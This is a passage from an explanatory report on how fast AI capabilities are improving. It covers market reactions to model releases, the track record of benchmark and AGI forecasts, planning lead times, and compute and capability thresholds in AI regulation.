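| Deloitte | After 2023 | 56 people, mainly corporate secretaries and lawyers | Auditing and consulting |
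| PwC | Published September 2026 | About 600 US directors | Auditing and consulting |
| WTW | Published July 2026 | Directors and officers worldwide | Insurance, including cover for directors |

The commercial interest affects which results reach the headlines, though it is no reason to dismiss the answers. "Only 26%" is better advertising for a consultant than "62% already do this". It would be more useful to ask directors whether AI had improved faster than their last plan assumed, and whether they had changed the plan as a result.

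Many directors also have little direct experience of using the models in their board work. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) found that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardised AI for board activities. Most respondents didn't know whether their directors were using such tools. Directors who rarely use a frontier model will learn about progress mainly from management, consultants and the news.

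### Share prices around model releases

Surveys can't show what directors were reacting to, but share prices have exact dates. An event study uses those dates to estimate how investors responded to a kind of news. The researcher first estimates how a share normally moves with the market, then calculates its abnormal return around each event:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × R_m)

where R is the return on the share, R_m is the return on the market, a is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and b is its sensitivity to the market. If a is zero and b is 1.5, a share that gains 3% while the market gains 1% has an abnormal return of 1.5%. Adding up these returns over several days and averaging over many events cancels out some of the unrelated news.

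Share-price reactions to new models show how much those models surprised investors, not how fast AI is improving, because prices already include the progress investors expect. If everybody expected time horizons to double every four months and they did, new models might not move prices at all. A reaction therefore suggests that a model was better, cheaper or more profitable than investors had expected.

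Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured AI use from records of 380 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models, between January 2024 and April 2026. They combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one measure, then estimated each company's "AI beta", which is how closely its shares moved with that measure after allowing for the market. Each week they sorted companies by their AI beta over the previous 13 weeks. Shares in the highest fifth outperformed those in the lowest by an average of 0.604% a week.

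They then looked at 29 releases from five frontier developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 from other companies. From the day of a frontier release to five trading days later, the high group beat the low group by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns, such as those linked to company size, reduced the difference to 0.9%. The 1.7% difference is significant at the 1% level, but the 0.9% difference is significant only at the 10% level, meaning random variation alone would produce a difference that large up to one time in ten.

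Part of that gain would have happened without a release. The high group gained 0.343% on the low group even in weeks with no frontier release, so releases account for perhaps 1.4 percentage points of the unadjusted figure. The adjusted gap averages about 0.53% over all weeks, so a release accounts for only about 0.4 points of the adjusted figure.

Releases from the other companies may have had no effect. Starting five days before such a release, the gap between the two groups grew to about 2%, compared with 3.5% for frontier releases. The chart covers about three weeks of trading, and at its average weekly rate the gap would reach nearly 2% in that time anyway.

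So investors seem to respond more to frontier models than to others, which somewhat supports the idea that they care about capability. But Borri and colleagues classified releases by developer, not by how far each model moved the frontier. An AI beta also measures a stock's link to growing use of AI, which is closer to adoption than to capability. AppLovin, which sells advertising software for mobile apps, had the highest average beta of the current S&P 500 companies. The technology sector's average was close to zero.

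The high group kept gaining outside release weeks, when there was less news about new models. Borri and colleagues point out investors may have been revising their views about which companies AI will help or harm. They also warn that their two years of data cover an early and unusually fast phase, and that developers are probably over-represented among OpenRouter's users.

### Bond yields and better models

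Government bonds might reveal more about investors' long-term expectations. If people expect AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone, they have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should rise. In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found instead that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases of a set of mostly closed AI models.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 24 closed and 23 open-weight. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points between 15 trading days before a closed release and 15 days after it. They rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open releases. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

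He also checked whether the model's ability mattered, which is the most direct test here of whether markets respond to capability. He compared releases with high and low scores on LMArena, where users choose between answers from two unnamed models, and releases near the frontier with those further behind. He also compared releases around which forecasters brought forward their predicted dates for artificial general intelligence with those around which they pushed them back. None of these differences consistently explained the movements in yields, but whether a model was open or closed did.

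An open model and a closed one can use much the same technology. If yields respond differently to the two, investors may be thinking less about how fast AI is improving than about who will profit from it, how widely it will spread, or who will need to borrow to build it.

The study can't rule out an effect of capability, because splitting 47 releases into groups leaves few in each and LMArena scores may miss abilities that matter to the economy. The 47 windows also overlap heavily. Each covers 31 trading days, and they all fall within about three years, so an average trading day is in about two of them. Björkegren's regression handles this by assuming that the effects of different releases add up. The results would be misleading if companies tended to release closed models when yields were falling for other reasons.

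### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

A large market reaction to a model's release does not necessarily reflect how capable the model is, as two Chinese releases show. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and both models were close to the frontier when they came out. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares price changes around the two releases.

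| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |

The two indices fell by nearly the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most. R1 mainly hurt firms that supply computing power, such as the chip designer NVIDIA. R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much to use as OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that AI companies might need fewer chips than they had assumed. Analysts later doubted DeepSeek's cost figures, and demand for chips did not fall in the following 18 months.

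The release of Kimi K3 brought no comparable news about cost. Running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but over three times as much as on some slightly weaker models. Shares fell most at Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that now had another strong competitor. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but their shares fell by only about 1%. Taboga attributes this to their other businesses, which give them customers and ways to make money from AI even when someone else has a better model.

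Taboga did not adjust these returns for the market or try to isolate the effect of either release. Both periods were in an earnings season, and the July one also coincided with a wider drop in semiconductor shares and a renewed escalation of the US-Iran war, so the similar index losses could be a coincidence. The differences between companies are more informative, because market-wide news doesn't easily explain why Zhipu AI lost so much more than Alibaba.

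The timing of the R1 reaction also suggests that capability was not the main concern. DeepSeek published R1 and its test scores on 20 January, but most of the price movement came between the 24th and the 27th, after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. Kimi K3 moved prices almost immediately. Its release ended Zhipu AI's lead among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index, so the speed of progress mattered directly to Zhipu AI's shareholders.

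## How past forecasts of AI progress have done

Forecasts give a number and a date, so anyone can later compare them with what happened, whereas share prices show only whether news surprised investors.

### A trend line tested on its own past

Ho and colleagues tested how well the trend in their index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, could forecast progress. They fitted a straight line to the scores of frontier models released before September 2024, extended it by a year, and compared it with the models released in that year. The line slightly underestimated the new models' scores.

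They picked the starting date to make the test hard. The first reasoning models arrived that month, and every model that set a record on the index afterwards was a reasoning model. The test therefore covered a major change of method that was absent from the forecast's data, which makes it stronger evidence than a test that began in a quieter period.

"Slightly" refers to index units, though, and a small error on the index corresponds to a large error in time horizon. Extending the slower pre-April 2024 trend for a year would have given a forecast 0.34 units too low, which means a time horizon 3.5 times too short. The line in the backtest was probably closer, since it included a few months of faster growth.

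This was also only one test, over one year. The next will come in October 2028, for which Ho and colleagues forecast a score of about 4.4. They forecast a corresponding time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula converts a score of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, so these seem to be full weeks of 168 hours, and such a task would take a person around a working year or more.

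So far the forecast looks good. Growth of 0.55 units a year from GPT-5's score of 2.65 in August 2025 gives a score of 3.34 in November 2026, which corresponds to a time horizon of about 38 hours. That month METR found that models could finish tasks that take people about a working week. But METR's figure is rounded and comes from a new set of tasks, so the forecast could still be off by a sizeable amount. The steeper slope since April 2024 would have given 72 hours.

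Ho and colleagues also checked whether planners could use the index to detect a change in the trend as it happened. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed, so an alarm is a reason to look for other evidence before changing a plan.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

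In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subject and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Most superforecasters had placed in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

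| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Four such misses are less likely than one to be bad luck, but they are weaker evidence than four misses on unrelated questions would be, because improvements in the same kind of model lay behind them all.

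The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide companies would capture directly from the air were 32 to 60 times too high.

Individual participants also failed to beat a formula that just extended the current trend, and so did the median of the whole group. This gives some support for planning on trends, but the comparison covers all 38 questions with known answers, and many of those were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur, which suit a simple formula.

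People who followed AI closely did much better over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI scores on five benchmarks a year later. Most of them had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

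| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
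| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 reached 24% early enough for some respondents to know about it. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend, while others expected companies not to publish high hacking scores. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was likewise unrelated to beliefs about the risk of human extinction. How well someone forecasts benchmarks a year ahead is therefore little guide to how far to trust their forecasts for the next decade.

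The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters since June 2025. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so the experts had expected about two correct answers for 2026 and the model gave five. The forecast was still clearly too low, but a gap of three problems is a much smaller miss than reaching the 2030 score four years early suggests.

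In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 in the 2025 survey, has been surprised too. In January 2026 she expected the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, so she raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week is at the top of her first range and less than half of her second guess, so she may have corrected too far.

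Early in 2026, others argued that the fast trend would soon end. They said companies had made quick gains by using more compute for reinforcement learning, which had started from a low base. Once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of their compute, companies would no longer be able to scale it up tenfold, and the doubling time would return to about seven months by 2027. There is no sign of this slowdown yet. At seven months per doubling, Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would have grown to about 17 hours in a year, less than half of what METR found.

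| Forecast for 2026 | Made | Predicted | Latest result | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), median expert | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% | 33% | Too low |
| 80% time horizon, median expert | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May | Open, very likely too low |
| 50% time horizon, Cotra | January | 24 hours | About 40 hours | Open, too low so far |
| 50% time horizon, Cotra's revision | March | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours | Open, too high so far |
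| Epoch Capabilities Index, Cotra | January | 169 | 174 | Too low, unless a change of method moved the scale |
| Slowdown towards seven-month doublings | Early 2026 | Begins in 2026 | 3.6 months | Open until the end of 2027, wrong so far |

Forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high. Broad panels of experts have repeatedly underestimated progress, while people who track AI for a living or as a hobby have made smaller errors, in both directions. Even they can be slow to adjust. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who was surprised by Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, raised his expectations, and was surprised again by Opus 4.6.

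### Revenue, risk and public concern

The 421 forecasters were less accurate in predicting what would happen outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion.

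The forecasters made the opposite mistake about public concern, overestimating it. In late 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The forecasters expected this share to reach 2%, but it rose only to about 0.6%. They had predicted the year's benchmark scores fairly well, but in 2025, at least, fast progress did not translate directly into public urgency.

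The forecasters had mixed results in predicting danger. They correctly thought OpenAI would probably raise its risk ratings for hacking and for models acting on their own. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", but it did. Many had doubted that a model could give useful help to people with little training.

Cotra's own forecasts followed the same pattern. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025 and much too pessimistic about revenue. This is the reverse of the common complaint that AI does well on tests and poorly in business.

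But revenue shows only that customers are paying, not whether productivity has risen or jobs have been lost, and forecasts of those have hardly begun to resolve. The expert panel expects people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040, and it expects the capacity of the largest data centres to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites a new round of one-year predictions about revenue and public opinion, which are also still open.

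### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland. It makes many specific predictions, so it is easier to check than most writing about superintelligence.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. The result depends partly on how they combine the predictions. In February, a plain average over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%.

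| AI 2027 prediction | Result | Prediction was |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% | Much too high |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| A $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October | Too early |
| 80% time horizon, central path of the authors' model | 1.04 times the predicted pace | About right |
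| 80% time horizon, path on the published graph | 0.66 times the predicted pace | Too high |

The last two rows differ because the forecast's graph showed the wrong curve. A reader who relied on the graph would have expected too much progress, even though the underlying model was nearly right.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI does all programming by early 2027. By January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote it, thought the equivalent milestone would probably come roughly three to five years later than in the scenario. They call this milestone the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. They have since moved their median dates earlier.

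| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists METR's revised tasks and the strong results of Opus 4.6 among the reasons for the April change. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The second change is a judgment, since no measurement shows what time horizon is enough to replace a programmer.

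Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged this weakness in August and added a method that avoids it. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

months to go = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the present speed-up, U is the speed-up that an Automated Coder would give, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. Anthropic's staff reported a present speed-up of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A value of 1.2, the top of the range in METR's trial, would push it back to May 2029. METR thought its trial understated the benefit, so 1.2 is probably too low, but uncertainty about the present speed-up can still move the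 date by more than a year and a half.

The August forecasts were also wide. Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. News reports that give only his median leave out this uncertainty.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their minds much faster, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they took the report to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

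They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At this milestone, which comes after the Automated Coder, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their simple extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 estimate, gives February 2027. Several of the methods rely on Anthropic's reports about its own staff or on the same METR estimate, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. METR's lowest alternative estimate puts Anthropic's pace at only 1.1 times the old one, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). If AI caused 80% of that increase, as METR guesses, it would be speeding up progress by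 about 8%, and the case for the November revision would mostly disappear.

### Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, are much harder to score, because most forecasters give dates that are still in the future. In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues cover expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power and extrapolated trends. They identify the lack of forecasts with known outcomes as one of the field's main gaps, and they want independent groups to test the most influential models. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, with human researchers directing and checking the work.

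Surveys show that forecasts have moved earlier. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These two medians are 69 years apart, although the questions sound similar. Rewording a single question can shift the result by 10 to 15 years.

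Sarma and colleagues think the common direction strengthens the signal because the methods are independent. That independence is doubtful, since survey respondents and prediction-market traders read the same news about new models, and many forecasters use the same METR chart. A shift towards earlier dates also shows only that people now think their old forecasts were too late, not that they predicted well, and their new forecasts could be wrong too.

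Still, the date in at least one well-known older forecast looks hard to defend. Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated when companies could afford the computing power to train transformative AI, with a central estimate in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the report foresaw the AI boom but that its date is no longer plausible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still expects AGI much later than *AI 2027* does. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this agreement in 2050 if it happens. Under the panel's demanding definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that could only do AI research would not qualify,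 so the difference in definition explains part of the 23-year gap, but probably not all of it.

### The changes of view in November 2026

METR's report also affected people outside the AI Futures Project. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led AI safety at the US government's testing centre, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

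*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano cited METR's finding and hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. The mathematics is useful additional evidence because outsiders can check it, whereas most of the evidence behind METR's judgment is confidential.

Others reacted partly to Christiano. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, had already begun to expect major changes within months, and wrote that the interview pushed him further. So the November revisions shouldn't count as independent readings of the evidence. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, many of these forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

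Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the changes but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many forecasters were making adjustments they should have made months earlier. That fits the run of benchmark forecasts that were too low, but it doesn't show that the new dates are right. Cotra, for example, corrected an underestimate in March and may have overshot.

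Christiano's forecast of one in three is also hard to refute, because it could still have been reasonable even if no superintelligence exists in November 2027. The claim that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 is easier to test. Some earlier evidence should be available by the summer, including whether Anthropic's capability scores are still rising at about twice their old rate.

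Sceptics have several replies. Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. The question is fair because revenue was what forecasters had underestimated most in 2025. Both can be true for a while, because METR's estimate includes internal models that customers can't yet buy. If revenue growth keeps slowing after those models reach the market, the objection will be much stronger. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also includes AI's continued difficulty in running a business in the year's evidence, and gives four reasons why long timelines remain possible.

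Another objection is that growing investment explains the trend. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress stops looking exponential once you control for that growth. On this view, if investors lost confidence, improvement would fall back to the slower pace at which chips get better.

Ho and colleagues' estimates suggest that this is overstated. They calculate that if training compute stayed constant, better algorithms would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the total trend, although their range runs from 0.1 to 0.5. Kaplan also credits algorithms with most of the recent gains. But companies pay for the researchers and experiments that produce better algorithms, so a fall in investment could slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in compute. Investment kept rising throughout the past few years, so the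 successful forecasts from that period have not been tested against a fall.

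## Planning when the trend is uncertain

Institutions can plan without agreeing on a date for any AI milestone if they know how long their own decisions take to have an effect. If a measure needs L months to start working and time horizons double every d months, horizons grow in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/d)

Most of the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. In 18 months, time horizons would grow to about 6 times their current length if they double every 7 months, 18 times if they double every 4.3 months, and 32 times if they double every 3.6 months.

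| Time a measure needs | Growth at 7 months | At 4.3 months | At 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 18 months | 6-fold | 18-fold | 32-fold |
| 3 years | 35-fold | 330-fold | 1,000-fold |

The doubling time hardly matters for a one-month project, but over three years the fastest and slowest projections differ by a factor of almost 30.

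### Which decisions depend on the doubling time

Suppose a government wants a protective measure working before AI can complete software tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. In November 2026, METR reported that AI could complete tasks that take a person a working week. Going from a week to a year takes 5.6 doublings, or about 40, 24 or 20 months at the three rates. The government can find the latest month to start work by counting back from the end of that period by the time the measure needs.

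| Time the measure needs | Latest start at 7 months | At 4.3 months | At 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | In 39 months | In 23 months | In 19 months |
| 18 months | In 22 months | In 6 months | In 2 months |
| 3 years | In 4 months | 12 months ago | 16 months ago |

At any of these rates, the government should start the three-year project now and can leave the one-month job for later. The doubling time matters much only for the 18-month law, because legislators have either almost two years or about two months to pass it.

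The starting point matters as much as the rate. OpenAI's agents had a time horizon of perhaps three hours on the company's real research tasks, which is 9.4 doublings short of a one-year task. From that starting point, the three-year project could be delayed by 30 months at the slowest rate and 4 months at the middle one, but at the fastest it would finish 2 months late even if it started now. People concerned about work that a program can check therefore have less time than those concerned about messier jobs.

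Software flaws and biological threats are at opposite ends of this scale. A few weeks' head start may have been enough to patch software against Mythos Preview, but the biological defences that Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, take much longer to set up. They also point to decisions that a government can't reverse, such as exporting advanced chips. If chips run short in a later crisis, the relevant decisions will have been made months or years earlier.

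Governments can shorten some lead times. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, less than four weeks after the piece was written. Auditors hired in a hurry may do a poor job, but the difference between that deadline and 18 months shows that governments choose much of a law's delay.

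### Dates taken from extrapolation

The simplest way to plan is to extend the trend to the date when AI is projected to gain the ability that matters, then work back from that date. The semiconductor industry did this for decades with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to Sarma and colleagues, the industry's association based its technology roadmaps on it so that chipmakers, investors and governments could coordinate their spending. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because any company that fell behind the trend would lose to its rivals.

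This precedent is encouraging for AI companies but not for a health ministry. Chipmakers were predicting something they controlled, and they could spend more when they fell behind. A ministry planning for 2029 can't make AI companies keep to the schedule.

The slope has also become steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 revision, takes the faster rate to suggest a median of three years until artificial general intelligence. Anyone who had used the old slope to set a date would have had to change that date.

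Sarma and colleagues propose treating dates as scenarios. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and planning for AI could work the same way. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and specific predicted dates as weak ones. They also want forecasts to be conditional on policy, since an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given action would change it. This approach is sensible, but planners still need at least a rough probability for each scenario to decide how much to spend on it.

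### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies a rule to every model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The 10^26 threshold entered US policy in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order required developers to report on models above it. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's legislature used 10^26 in SB 1047, together with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which still defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

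Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an inspector can check it afterwards, without anyone having to agree on what the finished model can do. A hypothetical cluster of 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take 58 days to reach 10^26 operations.

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that some of these models set performance records. Under California's SB 53, a developer that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, but it only has to publish a transparency report before releasing a model that is itself above that threshold. The law would therefore not require a report for most of the year's Claude models, however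 capable they were. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below California's threshold but above the European one.

The implications for international agreements could be worse. *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) notes that many proposed agreements rely on monitoring the computing clusters big enough to train dangerous models. If much smaller clusters are enough, inspectors would have to find and watch many more of them. A commenter replied that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may still be above the threshold. The rules would then cover the best models for now, but a competitor might later match them with less compute.

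Lowering the training compute threshold would help only for a while. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, so a threshold meant to catch it would have to fall 27-fold in three years. A threshold meant to single out the most expensive projects would have to rise because companies keep spending more, so no fixed number can serve both purposes.

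A model can also become more capable after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish gains from letting a model compute for longer, improving the software around it, and giving it restricted assets such as classified data. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. For restricted assets, they cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

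One objection is that most impressive demonstrations of this kind used models at or near the frontier, so the underlying model is still the best place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain useful, but argue that more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available models become more capable. They suggest adding rules for companies, cloud providers and systems built on top of models. But rules for companies don't reach people who download open-weight models, and monitoring cloud customers raises serious privacy issues. Most of the paper's contributors work at Google DeepMind, which would be subject to rules on frontier models, but their technical point is sound regardless.

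A compute threshold is still useful as an easy first filter for deciding which developers have to talk to the government. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but changing the threshold would take a new law.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different limit, based on the base model's prediction error. Companies would agree not to push this error below a certain level until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan likes the idea of common limits but warns that this one would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which the limit would not capture and which may create its own safety problems. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measurements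 of how much AI contributes to building its successors.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold ties a rule to what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers name dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with only basic technical knowledge make a biological weapon. A developer can test for this ability by asking novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing their success rates.

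Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to risks, includes a threshold for the speed of the company's own progress. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold. First, it must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating that research, not from growth in compute or other inputs.

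In August 2026, Anthropic said it had not reached a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. By early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued the same week that Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

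Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. METR's main estimate of 1.9 compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 20% above that average, the ratio would be 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6, well short of the threshold. The policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so the company could cross the threshold on the basis of a forecast. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold, and its published data aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed it.

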